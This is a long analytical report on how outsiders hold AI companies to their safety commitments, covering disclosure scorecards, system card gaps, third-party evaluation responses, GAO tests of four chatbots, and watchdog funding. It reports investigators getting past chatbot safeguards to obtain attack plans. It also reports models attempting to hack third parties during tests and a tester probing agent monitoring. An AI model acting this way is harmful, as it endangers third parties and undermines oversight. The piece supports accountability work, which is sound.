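A company's silence should count against it more if it would probably have spoken up had it kept the promise. Suppose that half of all companies keep any given promise, and that those that break one never claim otherwise. If 95% of companies that run a bug bounty announce it, the chance that a silent company has one is only about 5% (0.025 ÷ 0.525). If only 30% of companies with good security describe it, the chance that a silent company has good security is still about 41% (0.35 ÷ 0.85). These numbers are invented,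 but companies do have more reason to announce a bounty than to describe their security, since a bounty that nobody has heard of attracts no reports. The eight zeros on the commitment to reward outsiders for finding flaws are therefore probably better evidence of a broken promise than the 11 zeros on security.

Later evidence also suggests that some companies could have disclosed more about their security than they did. When Wan and colleagues scored a partly different group of companies in 2025, eight of the 13 disclosed how they protected their model weights, and some of them had published the information in response to the study. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, though both had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. But outsiders still can't tell from these disclosures whether the protections exist or work.

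### The AI Safety Index

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* relies more on expert judgement. Staff at the institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered.

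| Company | Grade | Score (A+ is 4.3) | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, although Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by only a hundredth of a point. Companies that take safety seriously may just be more willing to answer questions about it. But answering also helps a company's grade directly, because it gives the reviewers more evidence and is itself one of the 37 indicators. The grades therefore mix safety with openness, and the institute acknowledges that it is difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It also says that it can't verify companies'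 claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. SaferAI's study of safety frameworks had a similar limit, since it scored what companies had written down.

Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It told Axios, for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that its customers can add the safety controls they need, and that openly available models are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. The objection has some merit. Outsiders can study open-weight models more freely, yet one of the indicators scores companies on whether they stop users from removing safeguards by retraining the model, which is very hard once users have the weights. But this doesn't explain why Mistral came last, since Alibaba and DeepSeek also release open-weight models and scored higher. A company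 that releases open-weight models can still publish a safety framework, which the reviewers said Mistral had not done.

The institute has also long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, as Axios points out, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. Another reviewer is the president of Encode, whose general counsel had sided against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A company that kept all its promises could therefore still lose credit for disagreeing with that call.

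The institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", and that it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. Readers can check its evidence, which it publishes along with the survey answers, but not how each reviewer used that evidence, because the individual grades are confidential. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, published a reason for every score.

### What system cards leave out

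Outsiders can rarely repeat a company's internal tests, so they depend on the system card to explain them. Stein-Perlman argued in 2025 that the reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly did not support the companies' claims that their models were safe. He mainly objected that the companies seldom explained why their results pointed to safety. In three of OpenAI's four biology tests, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI still concluded that the model was just below its High threshold, and did not explain how it had decided this or what result would have changed its conclusion.

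Stein-Perlman also thought that the companies were underestimating their models. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skills, having given the model one attempt at each task. When it later recalculated the score to allow for several attempts, it got about 0.72. A user can often try several times and keep the best answer, so the higher figure may be closer to what the model can do in practice. None of this proves that the models were dangerous, and Stein-Perlman accepted that the companies might have had good reasons for some of their choices, but he argued that readers had no way to know.

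Reed and colleagues reached a similar conclusion more systematically. They compared the spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard they had helped write for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They checked, for instance, whether each report gave the number of test questions, described how the testers had prompted the model, and compared the results with those of human experts. STREAM came out after the reports, so the companies could not have followed it.

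Between them, the three reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly. No single report came close to that, so the companies could improve a lot by copying one another. For its best-documented test, Google DeepMind met only five of the 19 criteria that applied, even in part. None of the reports met the remaining seven of the 23 criteria. Among other things, the companies did not provide sample questions or full details of how they had drawn out the models' abilities, and they did not say what results would have changed their conclusions. Readers need that last item most, because without it a company can interpret almost any score as reassuring.

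Missing context can change how a result looks. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, they found that the model had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and might have equalled them on the other three. The comparison favors the model on one test because the experts took a harder version. Reed and colleagues caution that they looked at only three reports, and their impression is that reporting has become more detailed over time.

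Companies publish even less about AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents, such as coding assistants and web browsers that act for the user. By the end of 2025, only four had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, developers had published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no data from outside testing for 23.

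Almost all the agents from outside China run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the underlying model often has a card. But Leon Staufer, who led the project, argues that an agent's safety also depends on its tools, memory and planning. Unlike a chatbot, an agent may buy something or open an account before the user can catch a mistake. Staufer expects some weaknesses to become known only when somebody exploits them.

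### Are companies punished for disclosing more?

Outsiders are therefore more likely to find failures in paperwork and visible behaviour. A weak internal test or a neglected security programme may do more harm but is much less likely to appear in a list of broken promises.

Companies that publish more also give critics more material, as xAI did when it published its honesty score. Reed and colleagues chose to study OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because their reports were among the most detailed. Some other companies had published no report for their best model, or one with too little in it to compare, and so avoided a criterion-by-criterion count of their omissions.

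Companies may see this as a reason to disclose less. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. They suggest that good scores help to sell a model, while evidence of risk could expose the company to lawsuits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers may be more willing to let outside assessors in if the findings stay private, although the public would then not learn how serious any problems were.

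Scorecards, by contrast, favor companies that disclose more, because they treat missing evidence as a failure. OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest scores in both Wang and colleagues' study and the Safety Index, though critics have raised many objections to both companies' documents. In the transparency index, companies could clarify or add to their disclosures after seeing their first scores, and they gained almost ten points on average. xAI did not answer the Future of Life Institute's latest survey and fell from fourth place to seventh, though the reviewers also marked it down for other reasons.

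If companies were being punished for openness, they might disclose less. The transparency index's scores for 2024 and 2025 are hard to compare, because the researchers made the index harder, added new companies and kept only nine of the 100 indicators the same. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 to about 41, and the number of companies that submitted their own reports fell from 14 to seven. Individual companies that stopped publishing something provide better evidence. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computing and energy it used for training, but didn't in 2025. Even these cases don't show why a company disclosed less, and one company that declined to take part said its team was too busy.

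IBM scored 95 in the same index, the highest score any company has received, so a company can disclose almost everything on the list and stay in business. IBM and the next two companies in the ranking sell mainly to other businesses, which may value openness more than the public does. The five large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues infer that these companies want to avoid a very low score but see little benefit in a high one.

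None of these studies measures how much disclosure harms a company. That would require comparing companies that published their failings with companies that kept similar failings quiet, and seeing which lost more customers, lawsuits or staff. On the present evidence, open companies attract more detailed criticism and also get better grades. Nobody has shown that the criticism harms them more than silence would have, but a company may still hold back because it fears that harm.

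A scorer can keep companies from benefiting from silence by giving no credit for anything they haven't published, as Wang and colleagues did, but this is unfair to companies with a good reason for secrecy. Reed and colleagues used a more flexible rule from STREAM, which counts a missing detail as reported if the company says it left the detail out because it was sensitive, and a third party has seen it and vouched for it publicly.

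## What do companies do when an outsider reports a failure?

A company that hears about a failure from an outsider can fix the problem and credit the finder, fix it without telling anyone, dispute what the finding means, rewrite the rule it broke, or do nothing. Users mainly need the problem fixed, but outsiders can often see only whether the company announced a fix. For that reason, the most thorough study of how companies respond counts announcements.

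### What 449 evaluation reports led to

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center, Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models from these reports.

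Most of these findings called for no response, so the researchers narrowed the list twice. They first kept only adverse findings that rested on empirical evidence and concerned an identifiable model or developer. The findings also had to describe what could be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. This standard is sensible because a company can't easily dismiss a danger that the industry's own documents recognise. The researchers then applied criteria for significant risk that they had set in advance.

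| Stage | Findings | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 | – |
| Adverse findings about a credible hazard | 211 | 19% |
| Findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 | 85% |
| Findings with a specific and proportionate public response | 25 | 14% |

The other 154 of the 179 findings (86.0%) had no such response. To count, a response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding. A statement that the company takes safety seriously would not count, nor would a real fix announced without saying what had prompted it.

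The researchers also found documentation that policymakers had made some use of 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Casper and colleagues found limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to outside findings in ways others can attribute and verify. They compare AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal processes for responding to a finding, fixing the problem and checking the fix.

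The figures cover both invited evaluators and uninvited outsiders. Companies may respond less often to the uninvited ones, but the overall figure can't show whether they do.

### Does no documented response mean no repair?

The 86% may include problems that companies fixed, because developers often fix problems as part of ordinary work on a model. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before release. Users may get a slightly safer model with nothing to show that an outsider prompted the fix. Even when system cards mention outside testers, they often omit details of the testing method, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

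The definition of a response also excludes some things that a company might reasonably call one. For example, if a company announced a small fix for a serious problem, the researchers could judge it disproportionate and not count it. Companies had only about three months to respond to a finding from August 2026 before the study came out.

A company may sometimes be right to change nothing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative about a model outside the test's specific settings. A developer might investigate a finding, decide that the problem wouldn't arise in normal use, and leave the model alone. It should explain this decision publicly, but failing to do so is less serious than ignoring a real danger.

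The 14% could also overstate the share of problems fixed, since a company can document a mitigation that doesn't work. If all 25 documented mitigations worked, the share could still be anywhere from 14% to 100%, because companies may have fixed some or all of the other 154 problems without documenting it. If they had fixed half of those, for example, the share would be about 57% ((25 + 77) ÷ 179).

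The study therefore measures accountable response. This is still worth measuring, because when a company fixes a flaw without saying so, other developers don't learn that their models may have the same flaw, the person who reported it doesn't know whether to keep pressing, and nobody outside the company can check whether the fix works.

### How to tell a silent fix from no fix

The most direct way to find out how a company responded to a report is to repeat the original test on a later version of the model. If the flaw is still there, the company hasn't fixed it. If it has gone, the company may have fixed it because of the report, or general improvements to the model may have removed it.

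An experiment could show whether companies fix flaws because outsiders report them or because their systems are improving anyway. Outsiders could find 200 minor flaws, report a randomly chosen half, and wait three months before reporting the rest. Just before sending the second batch, they would test for all 200 again. If 60 of the 100 reported flaws and 45 of the 100 unreported ones were gone, general improvement would probably account for about 45 of the 60 fixes to reported flaws, and the reports for about 15. These numbers are invented, and the method suits only minor flaws, since nobody should delay reporting a dangerous one for an experiment.

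Outsiders can't always repeat a test. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders the access they need to reassess the risks. For failures inside a company, such as poor monitoring of its own agents, an outsider may have nothing to retest. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard for them to judge internal safeguards.

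In such cases, the best evidence would be the company's own records of when it received the report, what its staff concluded, what they changed and how they tested the change. An auditor could compare these records with a list of outside findings without publishing sensitive details. *FLARE-AI* (2026) discusses a shared system for reporting flaws, which would make this comparison easier if each report had a reference number and a date. The company could then mark each finding as fixed, under investigation or rejected, with a reason, which would distinguish an unannounced fix from a finding that nobody read.

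### The government tests of four chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, also published adverse findings on 18 November 2026, the same day as the Belfer Center study. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to examine how people could misuse commercial AI tools. In spring 2026, without telling the companies, its investigators tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help them plan attacks. All four provided usable information in under 12 hours, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

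GAO chose the four platforms using survey and web traffic data (MeriTalk, 2026). It randomly assigned two to a scenario in which an attacker wanted to cause mass casualties with an explosive device, and two to a scenario about economic harm from an attack on the electrical grid. Each platform's safeguards responded to some requests, for example by refusing them or suspending the account, but the investigators got past the safeguards.

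The investigators put the plans together from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. They then consulted experts, did further research and visited sites. GAO judged the plans largely viable. However, one proposed date didn't match any scheduled event and some maps were inaccurate, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). GAO did not publish its prompts or say which chatbot produced which plan.

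GAO agreed with Anthropic that GAO's tests captured one point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between platforms. It also changed some checks for safety reasons and did not test every instruction.

The most important limit is that GAO had no comparison group. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports Anthropic's objection that, without a baseline, the tests could not measure "uplift", meaning how much the chatbot adds to what a user could do without it. GAO conceded that the details in the plans were not novel and that many were on the internet. But it argued that the chatbots had completed in hours what could have taken weeks or months, as quoted in CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026).

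GAO didn't measure this difference, so the "weeks or months" is an estimate. When Anthropic questioned whether AI gave an advantage over ordinary searches, GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work, according to IBTimes UK. The tests show that a determined investigator could defeat the safeguards on all four platforms, but not how much more dangerous this made an attacker.

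### How the four companies replied

All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the tests, but some replies addressed the findings more closely than others.

OpenAI gave the most extensive response. It acknowledged that three of ChatGPT's answers fell short of its policies, and said that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused the prompts that had led to them. It also reran the requests behind 325 answers and found that the new model generally refused more often or gave safer alternatives. GAO did not independently verify these claims in its report. OpenAI complained that GAO did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators had added. GAO replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

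Anthropic accepted that a determined tester could get harmful content out of an AI system, the Associated Press reports in WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). The company told GAO that it layers its safeguards because it assumes any single one can fail. It also said it had added protections since the tests. In its letter, it asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps improve its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*.

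GAO had good reason to keep its methods from the public, but a company can't reliably fix a dangerous flaw that it can't reproduce. If an outsider gives the company too little detail, the outsider is partly at fault when the company doesn't make a specific fix.

Google said that GAO had tested earlier models and that the company had continued to strengthen its safeguards. It also said it expected users to follow its policy against using Gemini for dangerous activities, which is a weak defence against people planning an attack.

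SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, said it had improved "every layer" of its technology. It also said that it moderates accounts differently according to risk, and that GAO had used paid American accounts, which the company considers less risky than free or foreign ones. The investigators had shown that someone with such an account could get dangerous help, even if such accounts are less risky on average.

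One of the companies discussed more than 300 of the prompts with GAO. Its representatives said about a third of the answers were benign, another third were refusals and others redirected the user towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh of GAO replied that the investigators still "got the nefarious information" they wanted. Walsh has the better argument for this kind of danger, because an attacker who can keep asking needs the safeguards to fail only occasionally. The refusals matter if they make most people give up, but four tests by professional investigators can't show how often that happens.

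The tests came too late for the Belfer Center study, which included reports only up to August. Most of these replies probably wouldn't meet its definition of a documented response, because general claims of improvement don't identify a mitigation, and a better result from a newer model doesn't show that the company changed anything because of GAO. GAO won't follow up in its usual way because it made no recommendations. Walsh explained that it normally directs these to government agencies, whereas this was a review of private products. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, has promised an early hearing on AI risks, where senators could question the companies further.

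### Fixing, disputing, rewriting and ignoring

OpenAI fixed two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites for its user, and credited CAISI, the US government testing centre, with finding them (*Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025). An attacker could have exploited the flaws to control the computer systems available to the agent and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but later developed an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI presented the case as an example of outside testing leading to stronger safeguards. But OpenAI had invited CAISI to test the product, so it already wanted to hear about such flaws.

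Silent corrections are much harder to find because they leave little evidence. In the closest example from the GAO case, two platforms removed parts of the investigators' chat histories after providing the information. GAO couldn't determine whether this was a safety measure working late or an error, even though its investigators had used the products and could question the companies that made them.

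Companies more often dispute what a finding means than whether it is true. In the incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models took 19 actions during tests to try to hack third parties, including trying to put malicious code into an open-source project. OpenAI replied that the tests had used "reduced safeguards, under conditions that do not reflect ordinary use", as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

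The institute agreed with OpenAI about the test conditions, since it had switched off the filters that block hacking. It also wasn't sure when the models understood that their actions were real. OpenAI's reply is therefore a fair warning against assuming that ordinary users face the same risk. It is less convincing as an answer to the finding, because a test with the filters off is meant to show how a model behaves when nothing stops it.

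A company can also rewrite a rule so that what was a failure no longer counts as one. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI promised to clarify its wording before The Midas Project accused it of a breach, so it wasn't responding to an outsider. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on an outside review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols, but the report doesn't show that they did so because of criticism.

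Finally, a company can ignore the finding. When Reuters asked for comment on a safety index from the Future of Life Institute in late 2025, xAI sent an apparently automated reply saying that the traditional media lie. Seven other developers did not immediately respond, according to Mediafax's *Practicile de siguranță ale companiilor de inteligență artificială nu respectă standardele globale*, a Romanian article based on the Reuters report. But not replying quickly to a reporter is poor evidence that a company ignored the findings, and five of the seven answered the institute's own survey for the July 2026 edition of the index.

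### Does public criticism change products?

The best evidence that an outside report can lead companies to fix a failure comes from facial analysis. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, tested newer versions of these systems. All three companies had reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

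Raji and Buolamwini also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. These misclassified darker-skinned women 31.4% and 22.5% of the time, considerably more often than the updated systems from the three companies named in the first audit. This suggests that public criticism led to improvements beyond the general progress of the technology. But there are no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so they may have started from a worse position or improved just as much. The named companies also knew how the auditors would test them, and may have improved more on that test than in everyday use.

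The conditions were unusually favourable because the auditors could repeat the same test, the result was a simple number that embarrassed the companies, and fixing the problem made the product better for customers. Findings about frontier models are often harder to act on. A company may dispute whether the test reflects normal use, or find that a stronger safeguard also blocks legitimate requests. *Audit Cards* (2025) argues that audits can be effective only if the tests are technically rigorous and the results are used in decisions.

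Recent cases offer some evidence that companies make changes after public criticism, but there is usually no comparison to show whether they would have made them anyway. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic and pro-Hitler answers after the company had apparently added an instruction telling it to "not shy away" from certain claims. After a public controversy, xAI removed the instruction, according to FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models*. Given the order of events, the outcry probably mattered. OpenAI similarly tightened its rules for Sora 2 after an outcry over videos of real people. In both cases the failure was highly visible and the company could remove the cause fairly quickly, so they are weak evidence of how companies respond to a technical report on a rare danger.

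Critics may also persuade companies to write better safety frameworks. When SaferAI rated the frameworks in October 2024, Google DeepMind scored twice as high as Meta. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports that Meta had overtaken Google DeepMind by the next round in July 2025. The first rating may have encouraged Meta to improve, but Meta had also promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework by February 2025, so it would have had to write one anyway. Google DeepMind responded that SaferAI had not taken all of the company's safety efforts into account.

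Researchers sometimes miss the chance to find out whether criticism worked. In late 2025, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots by posing as teenagers planning violence. Eight provided actionable help, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026). GAO tested some of the same chatbots a few months later and also got help with planning attacks. These results don't show whether the companies had made their chatbots safer, because the tests were too different. CNN and its partner ran hundreds of tests on free versions, while GAO ran one long test on each platform and worked to get past its safeguards. A chatbot could have become much safer for teenagers and still have failed GAO's test. Repeating the first set of tests in spring would have been far more informative.

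### What a 14% response rate does to the chain

The findings in the Belfer Center study were already public, so the response rate is a rough substitute for the last factor in the earlier chain of probabilities: the chance that a failure has consequences once outsiders have found and reported it. The invented starting value for this factor was 0.5. Replacing it with 0.14, and leaving the others unchanged, gives

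0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.14 ≈ 0.034

The company would then end up worse off for about one breach in thirty, compared with about one in eight before.

If companies had quietly fixed half of the reported failures that had no documented response, the last factor would be 0.57 and the product about 0.14, slightly higher than at the start. But that figure would overstate deterrence, because the chain concerns whether a company loses more from a breach than it gains. A company that releases a model early and quietly fixes a reported flaw a month later makes the model safer, but it keeps whatever it gained from the early release and avoids embarrassment.

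Even a documented fix may cost less than the company gained, so 0.14 could be too high. The figure also comes from hazards in models, many of which involved no broken promise. Companies might respond more readily to an accusation that they broke their word, since it threatens their reputation more directly, or less readily, because admitting a breach could expose them to legal action.

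## How much time and money does outside scrutiny take, and who pays?

An outsider who finds a failure and wants it fixed may have to write it up, answer the company's objections and repeat the test on the next model. The watchdogs that do this work uninvited have very few staff and little money.

### How small the watchdogs are

The Midas Project, which accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex and Google over Gemini 3 Deep Think, began work in the summer of 2024. Late that year its founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only full-time employee. He told possible donors on the crowdfunding site Manifund (*The Midas Project*) that the group had spent less than $25,000, with help from volunteers. It had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants, enough for roughly another year. He hoped to raise another $119,000, and thought even $30,000 would let him hire a second full-time person.

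The advocacy group Encode had three full-time employees in October 2025, as Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*. Its founder was not one of them, because she was still in college. Encode also spends time on work other than watching companies, including lobbying, for which it reported $50,000 of expenses in a filing to the U.S. Senate (2025).

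A small organisation's accounts can be misleading. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of cases in which AI systems caused harm, is run by a nonprofit that had no revenue in 2023 and paid its two officers nothing, according to Cause IQ's *Responsible AI Collaborative*, a page of tax data. But the nonprofit's expenses go through a fiscal sponsor, another nonprofit that handles its money, according to Granted AI's *Responsible AI Collaborative*. The nonprofit has received grants, including $550,000 from the Waking Up Foundation and $100,000 from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving.

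METR, a third-party evaluator, is much bigger, but it works with developers as well as scrutinising them. It raised $13.6 million and spent $8.2 million in 2024, according to the tax filing in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. By November 2026, its website listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, plus leadership and policy staff.

| Organisation | Staff | Money | Basis of the money figure |
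|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | 1 full-time (late 2024) | Under $25,000 used in its first months | Founder's statement, unaudited |
| AI Lab Watch | 1 | No funding at its launch in 2024 | Founder's statement, unaudited |
| Encode | 3 full-time (October 2025) | $50,000 on lobbying; total budget not stated | Its own lobbying filing |
| AI Incident Database | 2 unpaid officers (2023) | Grants of $550,000 and $100,000 | Grant records |
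| METR | At least 32 (November 2026) | $8.2 million spent in 2024 | Its own tax filing |

AI companies are vastly richer than the groups that watch them. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) puts the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit parent at roughly $130 billion. Most of that is the paper value of a 26% stake in the company, which implies that the whole company is worth about $500 billion. OpenAI's charitable giving, unlike its valuation, can be compared with a watchdog's annual spending. OpenAI made $7.5 million in grants in 2024, nearly as much as METR spent in total.

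### The end of AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in 2024 and ran it alone, without funding or a legal entity. He scored companies on safety, kept a list of their promises and criticised their tests. In August 2025, he found that xAI had missed its own honesty threshold.

Stein-Perlman published the last of his 20 newsletter issues the following month, according to Reletter's directory entry *AI Lab Watch*. On a forum profile, he now lists the site as past work and says he is researching donation opportunities.

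When Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch, a reader suggested that he also make a simpler version that people would share. He replied in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* that a version designed for attention would be "effortful and costly and imperfect", and that he expected somebody else to make one soon. The Future of Life Institute publishes a scorecard for a wide audience, but its last two editions came out seven months apart, so it can't replace someone who reads a model card in the week of a release.

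Even while the site was active, one person couldn't cover everything at a steady pace. The archive of Stein-Perlman's *AI Lab Watch* newsletter has no issue between 4 November 2024 and 18 April 2025, though he kept posting elsewhere. That gap included the deadline for companies to publish the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul.

### How many hours does monitoring take?

Suppose a watchdog wanted to check every major model release. For each one, it would have to read the system card, compare it with the company's framework and earlier promises, save copies of any policies that had changed, run some tests, write up the results, ask the company for comment and deal with its reply. The hours below are assumptions, not measurements.

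| Task for one release | Assumed hours |
|---|---|
| Read the system card and related documents | 8 |
| Compare them with the framework and earlier promises | 8 |
| Archive policies and check them for changes | 2 |
| Run a modest set of tests and check the results | 30 |
| Write up the findings and have a second person check them | 10 |
| Ask the company for comment and answer its reply | 6 |
| Total | 64 |

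AI developers made at least seven major releases in September 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At that rate there would be 84 in a year, and checking them all at 64 hours each would take 5,376 hours. That would require 3.4 full-time employees, if each has 1,600 hours a year left after holidays, fundraising and administration. Without the testing, each release would take 34 hours and the year's work would require 1.8 employees.

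September may have been unusually busy. At four releases a month instead of seven, the full programme would need 1.9 people, and reading without testing would need almost exactly one. A watchdog with one employee could then just about read everything, if it did no testing or campaigning. The estimate also treats every release as equally demanding, but most checks would turn up little, while a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex could take weeks.

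This leaves out checks inside a company, which take longer and depend on access. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. At 40 hours a week, that is 120 hours on one part of one company's defences, nearly twice the time assumed for a whole release.

### The cost of running tests

Testing needs computing as well as people. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 of free model access to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. The largest institutional grant The Midas Project had received by late 2024 was $31,000, about one-thirteenth of that amount. An uninvited watchdog would have had to pay for the access, and it would have had nothing to analyse without OpenAI's transcripts.

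Computing is expensive enough to attract its own grants. Epoch AI is a research nonprofit that measures AI progress and tests models. Its *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant for computing from Coefficient Giving in July 2026. Divided among 84 releases, that would be about $7,100 each, although Epoch AI may also need the money for other research.

Human testers can cost less than their skills would suggest, because some of them do it partly for fun. Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models, runs an online arena where people compete to make models misbehave. One of the arena's roughly 15,000 users, a security engineer at a games company, entered more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000, or less than $10 a challenge, according to *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* in Forbes BiH, the magazine's Bosnian edition. In October 2026,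 Gray Swan and leading AI developers offered a prize pool of $300,000, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*. Sponsors get many attempts for their money this way, but they also decide what people attack.

### What donors will pay for

Donations pay for most of the independent work, as one would expect of a public good. They made up 99.7% of METR's revenue in 2024. Its wide range of supporters includes foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and METR presents that range in *Why donate?* as a way to keep its evaluations independent.

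Epoch AI depends much more heavily on one donor. Its page lists gifts of $70,000 or more, and Coefficient Giving gave about $47.8 million of the $50.1 million in gifts with stated amounts, or roughly 96%. That includes $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch AI also earns money from contracts, so Coefficient Giving's share of its total income is lower. But Epoch AI would struggle to replace the money if Coefficient Giving lost interest or disliked a result. Nothing on the page suggests that Coefficient Giving has used this power.

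Donors can also shape scrutiny by declining to fund some kinds of it. Johnston wrote that some institutional funders found The Midas Project difficult to support because its adversarial work brought reputational and legal risks, so he relied mainly on individual donors. This puts the watchdogs most willing to accuse a company at a disadvantage, although Johnston wrote that donors may also have been cautious because the group's first campaign had achieved little.

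Routine upkeep is hard to fund too. The AI Incident Database had more than 400,000 active users in 2025 and holds over 5,000 reports, which its staff and volunteers have to sort and label. Its founder, McGregor (2026), writes in *Funding the AIID* that he doesn't think philanthropy suits project maintenance. He wants companies that sell AI governance and compliance services to sponsor the database instead, in return for "direct input into the development of the database" and early access to its data. These companies benefit from good records of AI failures, but they also profit when AI looks risky, and might prefer the database to record the kinds of incident their products address.

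Nonprofit newsrooms have long had to deal with donors who care about the coverage. Proof News accepts donations to cover particular topics, but gives donors no right to review the reporting and names everyone who gives $5,000 or more in a year. Naming donors lets readers judge whether they had something to gain, but doesn't help with stories that nobody offered to fund.

### Taking money from the companies

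The Midas Project refuses money from companies in the industries it monitors and from their leaders, according to its donation page. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote on a forum that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI developers, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now accepts no donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

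At the other extreme, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and other organisations together to work on responsible AI, got 53% of its revenue from companies, according to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). It may be reasonable for a forum for cooperation to ask its corporate members to pay, but taking their money would be much more awkward for an organisation that had to accuse them of breaking their commitments.

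Corporate money doesn't always silence critics. PICO California, a community organising network, accepted $450,000 from the OpenAI Foundation and belongs to a coalition that has campaigned for more independent control of the foundation. Its director told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the grant came with no restrictions on advocacy beyond the usual rules for charities, and that PICO would stay in the coalition. But he also urged the foundation to give more, and an organisation that hopes for another grant has a reason to be careful about what it says, even if nobody asks it to be. Some critics made a similar complaint about OpenAI's $2 million programme for research on AI harms, calling it "grantwashing".

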